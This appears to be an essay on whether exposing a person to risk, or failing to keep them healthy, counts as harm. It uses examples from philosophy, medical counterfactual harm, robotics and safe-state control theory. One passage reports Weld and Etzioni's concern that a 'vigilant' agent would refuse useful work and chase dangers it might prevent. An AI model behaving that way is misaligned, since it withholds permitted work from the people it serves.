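# Counting Risk as Harm: A Definition of Harm as Failing to Keep a Person Healthy or Putting Them at Risk

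## What the definition says

Under the broad definition of harm, a system harms a person if it fails to keep them healthy or puts them at risk. A "system" here is whoever or whatever is in charge of someone's safety, such as a parent, an institution or a machine. A risk counts as harm if the system cannot stop it from ending in injury, even if no injury follows.

The definition combines three claims. The least unusual is that an omission can harm. On this view, a parent who leaves a child's infection untreated has harmed the child as surely as one who made the child ill. The second is that exposing someone to danger is itself a harm, so leaving a toddler beside an open well is harmful whether or not the toddler falls in. The third is that a risk the system had no means of stopping counts as harm in the same way as an injury the system caused. Someone could easily accept the first claim and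 reject the other two.

### Four ways to cross a road

Suppose a six-year-old crosses a busy road alone and arrives unhurt, unafraid and unaware that anything might have gone wrong. Most people would presumably say that her guardian had not harmed her, even if they were angry with him. Their answer might change if a car had hit her, and it might also depend on whether the guardian could have stepped in. The table sets out the four combinations, and its verdicts from ordinary usage are rough.

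| What happened | Could the guardian have stepped in? | Ordinary usage | Broad definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A car hits the child | Yes | The child suffered harm and the guardian let it happen | The guardian harmed the child |
| A car hits the child | No | The child suffered harm, but the guardian did not harm her | The guardian harmed the child |
| No car hits the child | Yes | No harm, though perhaps carelessness | The guardian harmed the child, unless he stood ready to pull her back |
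| No car hits the child | No | No harm, only a lucky escape | The guardian harmed the child |

The broad definition departs furthest from ordinary speech when no car hits the child and the guardian was too far away to help. It counts this case as harm even though nobody was hurt and nobody could have done anything. The result is less certain if the guardian was within reach. If he was looking at his phone, he left the child at risk, and the definition plainly covers him. If he was standing at the kerb with a hand out, it is doubtful that the child faced a risk the guardian could not stop, so the result depends on what "cannot prevent" means.

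The table also conflates two questions that Unruh separates in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*: whether Bob is in a harmed state, and whether Ann has harmed Bob. A child hit by a car is in a harmed state whoever is responsible, so in ordinary usage we can say that she suffered harm and that her guardian didn't harm her. The broad definition is about whether the system harms someone. But if the guardian harmed a child who arrived unhurt, there ought to be some harm that the child suffered, and it isn't obvious what that could be.

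### Harm as a setback to interests

Much of the modern discussion starts from the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who understood harm as a setback to a person's interests. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, he explains that people have an interest in something when they have a stake in it, meaning they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Some interests are in a person's larger goals, such as writing a book or raising a family. Others, which he calls welfare interests, are in things a person needs whatever their goals are, such as health. People have a stake in their health even if they do not want to be healthy. This suits a definition meant for those who look after others, since a child who wants to run into traffic still has a stake in staying out of it.

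Feinberg does not count disappointment as harm unless the person has lost something they had a stake in, and a passing wish does not create a stake. He notes a connection with risk, since a stake is literally what a gambler puts at risk. But a gambler who wins has lost nothing, and on the face of it neither has a child who gets across the road unhurt.

Risk has a definite place in Feinberg's fuller analysis of what it is for one person, A, to harm another, B. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, sets out the conditions:

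- A acts, in a sense wide enough to include omissions.
- A's conduct is faulty with respect to the risks it creates for B, because A intends the bad result or is reckless or negligent about it.
- A has no excuse or justification.
- The conduct has an adverse effect on B's interests.
- It also violates B's right.

Risk is relevant to whether A was at fault, but A has not harmed B until something bad happens to B's interests. Under the broad definition, by contrast, exposure to risk is itself a harm, and the guardian need not be at fault.

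Perry removes different conditions from Feinberg's list. Perry argues that fault, excuses and rights matter for blame and legal liability, but not for whether someone suffered harm. "A broken leg is a broken leg", however carefully the person who broke it was behaving. So Perry would agree with a defender of the broad definition that a blameless person can do harm, but they would disagree about whether harm requires an actual injury.

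### Worse off than what?

If harm makes a person worse off, their condition must be worse than some other state, which philosophers call the baseline. The two main candidates are how the person would otherwise have fared (the counterfactual baseline) and how they fared before (the historical baseline). Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, gives the standard counterfactual formula: an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off had it not occurred. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), a paper on how to measure harm, describes this as the most widely accepted definition and builds its own measure on a causal model of what would have happened otherwise. Zhou and Perry both defend versions of the historical baseline. In a survey of the concept, Zhou reports that there are still significant disagreements about what counts as harm.

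Most of the time the two baselines give the same answer. A car breaks the child's leg, and she is worse off than she was a minute ago and worse off than she would have been without the car. In odder cases the answers differ. Perry uses a Wisconsin lawsuit from 1927, Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway, in which two separate fires, each enough to destroy a man's house, joined and burned it down. Whoever started one of them did not leave the owner worse off than he would otherwise have been, because the other fire would have burned the house anyway. With the counterfactual baseline there is apparently no harm. Perry finds this absurd, and it is hard to disagree, since the man did lose his house.

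Feinberg has a case that seems to show a person can be harmed without ending up worse off than before. Someone wrongfully detains a model and so keeps her out of the Miss America pageant, where she would have won a million dollars. Feinberg says she is no poorer than she was, but she is much poorer than she would have been, and surely she has suffered harm. Perry replies that she did lose something she already had, the option of entering. This reply may help the broad definition more than Perry intended, because if a person can lose an option, perhaps she can also lose her safety.

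Feinberg imagines a doctor who treats a patient and improves his condition, but through negligence improves it less than she should have. The patient is better off than before, and better off than if she had done nothing, but Feinberg still says that she harmed him. Perry, following a footnote of Feinberg's, points out that this works only if the baseline is how the patient would have fared had the doctor done her duty. This comparison matters for anyone with a duty of care, and something like it must lie behind the phrase "fails to keep them healthy", because nobody can tell what counts as failing without a standard for what the system was supposed to do.

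If the two main baselines are applied to the child's health, her safe crossing is not a harm on either of them. She is as healthy on the far pavement as she was on the near one, and as healthy as she would have been had the guardian held her hand. The crossing is a harm only if her chance of injury is itself part of how well she is doing. Suppose that chance was close to zero on the pavement and one in a thousand in the traffic. Then, while she was in the road, she was worse off than before and worse off than she would have been with a hand to hold, so the crossing is a harm on both baselines. The case therefore depends on whether a person has a stake in safety for its own sake or only because injuries are bad, rather than on the choice between baselines that takes up so much of the literature.

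*Harm and risks of harm* (2022), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, takes the first option. It combines the historical baseline with the view that a person's wellbeing depends on getting what they want, and concludes that facing an unwanted risk is itself a harm. This may not cover a six-year-old who has never thought about the risk, because it's unclear whether the risk counts as unwanted.

### Risk-harm, outcome-harm and wrong

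Outcome-harm is the injury that a risk could lead to, such as being hit by a car. Risk-harm is the harm, if any, of being exposed to the risk, whatever happens afterwards. A pure risk is one that never turns into injury. Philosophers usually add that the person at risk doesn't know about it, so that fear cannot count as the harm. In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson gives the example of a woman with a heart condition that could kill her under enough stress. She never experiences that much stress, never learns of the condition, and lives as if she did not have it.

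In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes a case in which Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, who is on the pavement and never notices her. Rowe discusses the Risk Harm Thesis, which is the claim that imposing a risk of harm can itself be a harm, and lists Finkelstein, Oberdiek and Placani among those who have endorsed it. According to Zhou (2024), in *Undesirably risky affairs*, the dominant view has been that people exposed to risks of harm are not harmed by the exposure itself, though Zhou argues against this view.

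Even the Risk Harm Thesis is weaker than the broad definition. It is about imposing risks, as Beth does by driving, whereas the guardian may only have failed to remove a risk that other people's cars created. The thesis is also only that risk *can* be harm, so many risks may not be. Someone could agree with Rowe's opponents about Beth and still think the guardian harmed nobody.

Rowe also notes that on several plausible accounts Beth *wrongs* Adam, which may be true even if she does not harm him. A wrong is a breach of what one person owes another, and it need not leave the victim worse off. Harm can also occur without a wrong. In Perry's variant of the pageant story, someone innocently sends the contestant to Atlantic City when that year's contest is in Houston. She loses her chance and so is harmed, but nobody has violated her rights. Critics of the careless guardian can therefore object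 without relying on the broad definition, because he may have wronged the child by letting her cross even if he did not harm her.

### The First Law of Robotics

The best-known rule against both injuring people and allowing them to come to harm is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from his 1942 story "Runaround". *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) reprints the law, under which a robot "may not injure a human being" or, "through inaction, allow a human ...". In the podcast episode *The Laws Of Robotics* (Bartneck, 2021), the philosopher Sean Welsh illustrates the two halves with children. A robot must not push a child off a bridge into a river, and a robot on its way to buy milk must not walk past a child drowning in a pond.

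The First Law thus treats omissions much as the broad definition does. It is less clear that the law covers risk. A child who has crossed the road unhurt has not come to harm in the ordinary sense, and Asimov left "harm" undefined. Welsh and Bartneck wonder whether a robot should stop someone from eating fast food, since one greasy burger does little damage but a burger every night for twenty years might do a lot. In 1994 the computer scientists Weld and Etzioni asked, in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, how to turn the informal notion of harm into something a program could use. Later programmers have sometimes measured distance from danger instead of harm, as with the test robot in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024).

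Tait (2025), in *Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics*, shows how badly the gap can matter. If annoyance is psychological distress and distress is harm, a robot that might annoy somebody whatever it does can never do anything. Tait's remedy is to rewrite the law in terms of expected damage. For each option *a*, including doing nothing, and each person *h*, the machine works out

*d*(*a*, *h*) = E[ ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) *r*(t) dt ]

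where *r*(t) is the rate at which the option damages that person at time t, T is how far ahead the machine looks, and λ is the rate at which later damage loses weight. E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. Unless the person has given valid consent, the machine must keep this figure below a threshold, which Tait leaves to the legal authorities to set.

Tait's rule comes close to the broad definition, because expected damage depends on what might happen, not on what does. If a collision would do 500 units of damage and has a probability of one in a thousand, then, ignoring discounting, letting the child cross carries an expected damage of half a unit, even if she arrives unhurt. The machine has therefore broken the law if the threshold is 0.4, but not if it is 1. The broad definition has no threshold, so read literally, it counts any risk as harm. Tait's rule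 is also more lenient when every option is dangerous, because the machine complies by choosing the least damaging one. Under the broad definition, a system would have done harm whichever option it chose.

CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, already uses a similar but looser definition to sort incidents. It counts the "potential for harm" as AI harm, provided that it has a direct link to an AI system's behaviour. People who compile records of what goes wrong have good reason to log near misses along with injuries, but telling the guardian of an unhurt child that he has harmed her is a bigger step.

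## Failing to keep someone healthy: harm by omission

Under the first half of the broad definition, a father who stands by while his daughter runs in front of a car has harmed her, just as he would have by pushing her. Many philosophers would say that he allowed harm rather than did it, and that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. Woollard (2024) surveys the debate over this view in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*.

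### Doing and allowing

The best-known argument against the doctrine comes from the philosopher James Rachels. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but he finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thinks Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, by Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), gives several replies. Shelly Kagan points out that a factor can matter in some pairs of cases and not in others, so the one pair of cases about the cousins cannot settle the question. Warren Quinn argues that the doctrine is about justification. On his view, overriding someone's right not to be harmed takes a much stronger reason than overriding their right to help, even though unjustifiably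 letting someone die may be just as bad as unjustifiably killing them.

If Quinn is right, the broad definition obscures a moral difference by using "harm" for both acts and omissions. Suppose a teacher can save one pupil from a car only by pushing another pupil into its path. Under the broad definition, she harms one child whether or not she pushes, and nothing in the definition favours not pushing. Anyone who thinks she must not push would have to add a separate rule.

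The objection to the broad definition is weaker if it rests on the idea that the father did nothing, or caused nothing. Allowing harm is not the same as inaction. An actor can spoil a performance by not turning up, and a donor can let a starving child die by phoning to cancel a payment. On the simplest counterfactual theory of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In the encyclopedia's example, a houseplant dies because nobody watered it, so the failure to water it caused its death. The father's failure to hold his daughter back caused her injury in the same sense.

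One proposed test for telling doing harm from allowing it is whether the bad result would have happened if the agent had not been there. A swimmer would have drowned even if the passer-by who ignored him had not been there, so the passer-by only allowed it. But suppose the father had offered to walk his daughter to school so that her mother could stay at home. If he had not been there, her mother would have held her hand, so by this test he did harm. The test is unreliable, because it also implies that a torturer merely allows his victim's death if a colleague would otherwise have killed him. Still, it reflects a real difference between carers and strangers. Other people stop watching a child once somebody has taken charge of her, which is a reason to judge a carer's neglect more harshly.

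### The golf clubs

The counterfactual baseline makes no distinction between acts and omissions. This suits the broad definition, but it counts too many omissions as harm. In a case that *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom* credits to the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by the counterfactual formula Batman has harmed him, though hardly anyone would say so in ordinary life. This is known as the omission problem, and in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), Justin Klocksiem describes cases like this as one of the most serious challenges to the counterfactual account.

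The problem extends beyond golf, because almost everyone could give almost anyone else something useful. If withholding it is enough for harm, then nearly everyone is harming nearly everyone all the time. The broad definition doesn't count the original case as harm, because the definition is about health and Robin can be perfectly healthy without golf clubs. But it still counts Batman as harming Robin if he keeps a spare course of antibiotics that would have cured Robin's infection.

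### A default action

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson deal with the problem by comparing what someone did with a default action, which need not be "do nothing". Whoever applies the formula chooses the default to suit the question. For outcomes that one can list, the harm is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*_ā = *y\** | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max{0, *U*(ā, *x*, *y\**) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

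Here *a* is the action taken, *x* the circumstances and *y* the outcome. The default action is ā, and *Y*_ā is the outcome it would have produced. *U* measures how well off the affected person is. The sum runs over every outcome *y\** that the default might have led to. Each term is the person's loss compared with *y\**, or zero if they gained, weighted by the probability that the default would have led to *y\** given what actually happened.

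Richens and colleagues apply this to Alice, who could give Bob a set of golf clubs but doesn't. Bob's wellbeing is 1 with the clubs and 0 without them. Alice has no obligation to give them, so the obvious default is that she keeps them. Her action matches the default, so the difference in Bob's wellbeing is 0 − 0 and she has done no harm. If Alice is instead a clerk in a golf shop and withholds clubs Bob has already paid for, the default is that she hands them over. Bob would certainly have had the clubs under that default, so the difference is 1 − 0 and the harm is 1.

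The formula gives a sensible answer in both cases, but only because someone had already decided what Alice owed Bob. Richens and colleagues accept this and compare the decision to choosing a control group in a drug trial, where asking whether a treatment works means little until someone specifies what to compare it with. Later work also relies on a chosen baseline. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), for instance, measures the harm an AI expects from a decision against a baseline decision.

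### A default level of wellbeing

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, put the default somewhere else. Instead of a default action, they use a default utility *d*, a level of wellbeing that it is reasonable to expect for the person. They combine it with a definition of causation. Let *X* stand for what the agent does, *x* for what they actually did and *x′* for an alternative, and let *O* be the outcome for the affected person. Then *X* = *x* rather than *x′* causes *O* = *o* rather than *o′* if three conditions hold:

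- **AC1.** *X* = *x* and *O* = *o* both actually happened.
- **AC2.** If *X* had been *x′*, with some set of other variables *W* (possibly empty) held at the values they actually had, the outcome would have been *o′*.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of *X* would have been enough.

The agent's conduct harms the person if, in addition:

- **H1.** *u*(*o*) < *d*, meaning the person ends up below the default.
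- **H2.** *X* = *x* rather than some *x′* causes *o* rather than some *o′*, and *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o′*), meaning the person would be better off in *o′*.

The definition also has an optional condition, H3, for "strict harm." It requires *u*(*o*) ≤ *u*(*o″*), where *o″* is the outcome that would have followed from *x′* with nothing held fixed. This excludes cases in which the alternative would have turned out even worse.

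AC2 is the unusual part, and Beckers and colleagues need it for cases like Batman's heart attack. He dies a millisecond before being hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. Under a simple counterfactual comparison, the heart attack does not harm him, as with the two fires in the Kingston lawsuit. AC2 lets one hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, and on that assumption he would have lived if he had not had the heart attack.

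In the golf clubs example, H2 holds because Batman's keeping the clubs leaves Robin without any. But Robin had no reason to expect clubs, so *d* is his wellbeing without them. H1 then requires 0 < 0, which is false, so there is no harm. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs every season, *d* rises to 1 and Batman has harmed him. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping, where an untipped waiter may have been harmed in the United States but not in parts of Europe.

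They also mention someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. This case shows how the two repairs differ. Suppose the neighbour's wellbeing is 1 if the plants live and 0 if they die. On the default-action formula, the promise makes watering the default, so the person who made it does harm of 1. A stranger next door could also have watered the plants, but he made no promise, so his default is to leave them alone and his harm is 0.

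With a default utility, the promise entitles the neighbour to expect living plants, so *d* is 1. The person who broke the promise meets H1 and H2. Unfortunately, the stranger does too, since the plants would have lived if he had watered them, and the neighbour is below the default whoever is to blame. Richens and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which Eve robs Bob but would not have dared if Alice had given him a golf club. Any default high enough to make Eve's robbery harmful also makes Alice's omission harmful. Beckers and colleagues say that reasonable people can disagree about what to include in a causal model, so one could leave out whether the stranger waters the plants, but that amounts to deciding in advance that he is not responsible.

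"Keep them healthy" sounds much more like a default utility than a default action, because it sets a level of health the person should be at but leaves open who has to get them there.

AC2 also creates a difficulty for omissions. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while his officer, who has a duty to help if he can, stands on the bank. One sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put and the second sniper kills the soldier. A rescue attempt would have made no difference, because the first sniper would have shot the soldier. But AC2 allows us to hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, and on that assumption a rescue would have saved the soldier. So the officer harmed the soldier, and even harmed him strictly, because an actual rescue attempt would have left the soldier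 no worse off. The default-action formula, by contrast, gives a harm of zero.

Beckers and colleagues also object to the use of default actions. In their example, a doctor prescribes the recommended drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the formula gives zero harm, because the doctor followed them. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be the morally preferable action, so here one should compare the prescription with no treatment. This seems right about the allergy, but it also means that whether the doctor harmed the patient depends on which comparison one has in mind.

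### Two treatments with the same survival rate

In their main example, Richens and colleagues use their formula to distinguish two treatments with the same survival rate. Half of patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so survival is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so survival is also 80%.

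To work out the harm, they suppose that three facts about each patient determine the outcome. Half of patients are robust and would recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Patients on treatment 1 die only if they are resistant and not robust, and those patients would have died untreated, so treatment 1 kills nobody who would have lived. Treatment 2 kills everyone who is allergic, including those who are robust. If the allergy is independent of robustness, treatment 2 kills 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of its patients who would have recovered without it.

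| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who survive | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Survivors who would have died untreated | – | 30% | 40% |
| Deaths among those who would have lived untreated | – | 0% | 10% |

According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. To make a machine choose the same way, they score each treatment by the patient's expected wellbeing minus λ times the expected harm, where λ sets how strongly the machine should avoid harm. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 1 scores higher whenever λ is positive.

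The 10% figure assumes that being allergic to treatment 2 is independent of whether a patient would survive untreated, which survival figures can't confirm. If all the allergic patients would have died anyway, the treatment kills nobody who would have lived. If they would all have lived, the figure is 20%. A trial would show 80% survival either way. Richens and colleagues suggest using the worst case when the truth is unknown, which here is the smaller of the share who survive untreated (50%) and the share who die when treated (20%). But treatment 1 has the same survival rate, so its worst case based on survival figures alone is also 20%, and preferring it requires knowing how the treatments work.

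The result also depends on comparing each treatment with no treatment. Comparing the treatments with each other, still assuming independence, removes the asymmetry, because 16% of patients would die on treatment 2 but live on treatment 1, and another 16% would do the reverse. It isn't obvious why a doctor who has to give one of the two treatments should compare them with doing nothing.

Under the broad definition, there is no asymmetry. One patient in five dies with either treatment, and in each case the system has failed to keep the patient healthy. The definition counts both killing a patient and failing to cure one as harm, which will bother anyone who thinks the two differ.

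### An objection from medicine

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, question whether doctors should try to avoid counterfactual harm, which depends on what would have happened to the same patient under two different treatments. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so a patient will almost never find out whether he was one of the patients the treatment killed or one of those who would have died anyway. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that a policy based on such categories "requires a belief in metaphysical objects" that evidence can neither confirm nor rule out.

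Their more practical objection is that avoiding counterfactual harm will generally lead to more deaths. If a policy already minimises deaths, adding a constraint can't reduce them further. Suppose a better version of treatment 2 had an allergy rate of 18%. It would save 82% of patients and kill 9% who would have lived. With λ set at 1, its score is 0.82 − 0.09 = 0.73, against 0.80 for treatment 1. The machine picks treatment 1, and two more patients in every hundred die. A defender would have to accept these deaths, but could reply that they are worth accepting in order not to kill people, as many would say about refusing to take organs from one patient to save several.

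Sarvet and Stensrud describe an alternative they call interventionist harm. A treatment is harmful if the patient's expected outcome is worse with it than without it, given what the doctor can know about the patient. Trials can measure this. Neither of the two treatments is harmful in this sense, since both raise survival from 50% to 80%. Sarvet and Stensrud say they are not promoting either approach, but their argument raises more problems for the counterfactual one.

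The measurement problem also arises outside medicine. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) considers a judge deciding how strictly to treat someone under arrest, and finds that a penalty for harm to the public cannot be estimated from data if it depends on what the same person would have done under different decisions. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses such a measure, the share of people who do worse under the action that is better on average, and notes that this share can be large even when the average is good.

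Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, add another problem, which arises when there are three options. They invent a tuberculosis case with six possible outcomes, ranked from death to a cure without side effects. Strong antibiotics leave between a third and a half of patients worse off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave between a third and a half worse off than strong ones would. Someone who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would therefore switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave between two thirds and five sixths of patients worse off than no treatment would.

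This is a good reason not to compare treatments two at a time by counting who loses. It is a weaker objection to Richens and colleagues' formula, which accounts for how much people lose. With one fixed default, the formula also gives each option a single score, so the rankings can't form a circle. The circle appears when the default changes at each step, as it would if a hospital adopted each new drug as its standard of care.

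### A rule that never requires a rescue

A much simpler way to avoid the omission problem is to leave omissions out. Weld and Etzioni did this in 1994 with a rule for software agents that they called dont-disturb. Let *C* be a condition that matters, such as a file having a backup, *W*₀ the state of the world when the agent receives its orders, and *Wⱼ* the state after its *j*th action. The agent obeys the rule if, for every item θ and every step *j*:

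if *C* is true of θ in *W*₀, then *C* is true of θ in *Wⱼ*

The agent must not break anything that was fine at the start, but it has no duty to fix what was already wrong. If the condition requires all of Gore's files to be private but one is already readable, the agent may leave it that way. If the condition requires children to be out of the road, a robot must not lead a child into traffic, but it may ignore one who is already there.

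Weld and Etzioni use a historical baseline. Its practical advantage is that their rules can never conflict, because an agent that changes nothing breaks none of them. A duty to keep everyone healthy can lead to conflicts, since two children may need rescuing at once. Weld and Etzioni also assume that nothing in the world changes unless the agent changes it, but cars on a busy road move whether or not the agent acts.

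They did consider going further, with a "vigilant" agent that stops people from harming themselves. The ordinary "Do you really want to delete all your files?" message is a primitive example. But they expected users to find vigilance extremely annoying, and they worried that such an agent might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it might be able to prevent. An agent held responsible for every injury it fails to prevent always has something more urgent to do than the task it was given.

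### Who must keep whom healthy

It is hard to say what level of health the definition requires. Beckers and colleagues mention that the default for all people is to be "alive and healthy", but they immediately run into a problem with diseases for which surgery can give only temporary relief. A patient whose operation succeeds is still below the default, but it seems wrong to say that the operation harmed her. H2 avoids this problem by requiring a better alternative. The broad definition has no such condition, so on a literal reading a mother harms her son whenever he catches a cold. A more reasonable reading is that she must keep him as healthy as good care would.

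The broad definition applies only to a system in charge of someone's safety, and Richens and colleagues describe two cases that show how much this restriction matters. In the first, guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, so treatment 1 is the default. The doctor gives nothing, and the patient dies. A patient who died untreated was not robust, so treatment 1 would have saved him unless he was resistant, and the harm is 0.6. In the second case, a bystander with no duty of care fails to treat the patient. The default is not to treat, so the harm is zero, though Richens and colleagues add that the bystander's failure may still be reprehensible.

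Requiring a duty of care stops the clause from implying that everyone harms everyone, but it also introduces a circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against building morality into the line between killing and letting die, because "killing is worse" then becomes true by definition. Similarly, if failing to feed a child is harm only because parents have a duty to feed their children, that harm can't explain why they have the duty. This is a smaller problem for a definition aimed at people who are already in charge, since their duty can come from parenthood, a job or a promise. But we can't use the definition to work out who has the duty.

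Having a duty also doesn't settle how much care is enough. A parent could nearly always do more for a child's health, with another check-up, better food or a house further from the main road. If the default is the best possible care, every parent harms their children, so the omission problem remains within families. It remains almost in full for a public health service, which owes care to a whole population. The duty therefore has to be limited. Sarvet and Stensrud describe how medical ethics does this when outcomes are uncertain, by asking whether the doctor departed from a "standard of due care".

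With that standard as the default action, the clause gives plausible results. A father who is looking at his phone when his daughter runs into the road harms her if a car hits her and proper attention would have prevented it. Suppose instead that he chose a marked crossing, waited for the light and held her hand, and a driver ran the red light and hit her. He took the default action, so his harm is zero. On the broad definition as worded, however, he harmed her because he failed to keep her healthy. A defender who uses the duty of care to exclude strangers from the definition has to explain why it doesn't also exclude this father.

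## When the system cannot prevent the outcome

Once a car is about to hit the child, the father who waited for the green light may be as helpless as the father who was looking at his phone. Under the broad definition, much therefore depends on what "cannot prevent" means.

"Cannot prevent the outcome" could mean that the system never had an action that would have prevented the injury. If a lorry crashes through a child's bedroom wall at night, her parents could have done nothing to prevent it. Or it could mean that the system let a situation arise in which it can no longer guarantee a person's safety. A father can keep his daughter close, but if he lets her run ahead, at some point she will be too far ahead for him to catch her before she reaches the road. Engineers who work on cars and robots have a precise version of this second meaning.

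### Safe states

Distance from an obstacle is a poor guide to safety. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, gives the example of a car approaching a wall so fast that no braking or steering can prevent a crash, though it may still be several metres away. Engineers call this an inevitable collision state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) shows where such states begin. If the car can slow by at most 1 m/s each second, its highest safe speed at *x* metres from the wall is √(2*x*) m/s. At eight metres, that is 4 m/s. A car doing 5 m/s there is still undamaged, but it needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall.

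Unlike walls, children and drivers move, and a guardian doesn't know what they will do. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) therefore defines a state as safe if the system has some way of acting that avoids failure whatever the human does. In one of the paper's examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling her to take a bowl hurts nobody, but she may then put a metal bowl in the microwave. The chatbot can avoid this danger in advance by specifying a microwave-safe bowl.

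To write the definition down, let *H* be the set of states in which the person is healthy. Let Next(*s*, *a*) be the set of all states that could follow if the system takes action *a* in state *s*, given everything that others might do. The safe states are the largest subset *S* of *H* such that

for every *s* in *S*, there is an action *a* with Next(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *S*

A largest set with this property exists because the union of any two such sets also has it. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) calls it the maximal controlled invariant set, and *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) uses the older name "viability kernel" for the version without outside disturbances. On the second reading of "cannot prevent", harm is any state outside *S*.

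Engineers don't normally use the word "harm" this way. For Bajcsy and Fisac, a failure is a state in which someone is, for example, injured or financially ruined. A state from which the system can't be sure of avoiding failure is merely unsafe. The broad definition calls both states "harm".

To find the safe states, start with all the healthy ones and keep removing those in which every available action might lead out of the set:

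*S*₀ = *H*

*S*ₙ₊₁ = { *s* in *S*ₙ : some action *a* has Next(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *S*ₙ }

*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) treats the same procedure as a game in which a controller tries to stay inside the set. The states that remain after *n* rounds are those from which the system can guarantee safety for at least *n* steps. From any other state, events outside its control could lead to disaster within *n* steps. If there are finitely many states, the procedure ends when a round removes nothing.

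### Catching a child before the kerb

Suppose a child *k* metres from the kerb runs towards the road at 1 m/s, and her guardian, *d* metres behind her, runs after her at 2 m/s. He gains a metre every second, so he catches up after *d* seconds, by which time she has run *d* metres. He can guarantee that he reaches her by the time she gets to the kerb only if *d* is at most *k*.

The removal procedure gives the same result. In this example, time advances in one-second steps, distances are in whole metres, and a car may hit the child as soon as she leaves the kerb. Once the guardian reaches her, he holds her hand and she stays put.

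| Round | States removed | What could happen in the next second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Child at the kerb, guardian 1 m or more behind | She runs into the road before he reaches her |
| 2 | Child 1 m from the kerb, guardian 2 m or more behind | She reaches the kerb with him still at least 1 m behind |
| 3 | Child 2 m from the kerb, guardian 3 m or more behind | She is 1 m from the kerb with him at least 2 m behind |
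| 4 | Child 3 m from the kerb, guardian 4 m or more behind | She is 2 m from the kerb with him at least 3 m behind |

With *k* = 3 and *d* = 4, the fourth round removes the state. The child is unhurt on the pavement, three metres from the traffic, but she already counts as harmed. If the guardian had been a metre closer, he could have caught her at the kerb, and she would not count as harmed.

Bajcsy and Fisac also give each state a number. Leaving out an average they take over what the system might observe, it is

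*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of min over *h* of min{ *ℓ*(*s*), *V*(*s′*) }

Here *ℓ*(*s*) is how far the person is from failure now, *a* is the system's action, *h* is the human's action and *s′* is the next state. *V* is the closest the person comes to failure if the system does its best and the human does the worst thing possible. If *ℓ* is the child's distance from the kerb, *V* is *k* − *d*. With the guardian one metre behind, the child gets no closer to the kerb than two metres. With the guardian four metres behind, *V* is −1, so she could be a metre into the road before he reaches her.

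These figures overstate the guardian's ability to reach her, because they assume he starts running at once. If he takes half a second to react, he needs *d* + 1 seconds to reach her, so with *k* = 3 he has to be within two metres.

Unlike the car in front of the wall, the child may be fine. If she stops for a second to look at a cat, the guardian closes two of the four metres and she is safe again. In that case the harm lasted a second and left no trace, which is odd for a harm. If the definition instead counted only injuries that have become inevitable, it would add very little to outcome-harm, because whether an injury is inevitable depends on whether the child is going to keep running and whether a driver is going to hit her.

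### When no state is safe

So far, a child holding her guardian's hand has counted as safe, but cars sometimes mount the pavement. If that could happen at any moment, every action might lead to injury, so the first round removes every state. The definition then counts everyone as harmed all the time and no longer distinguishes a guardian who holds the child's hand from one who lets her run.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes the same problem for a car on a motorway. It calls an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. A car with other cars on all sides has no such action, and it can avoid that position only by "staying in the parking lot".

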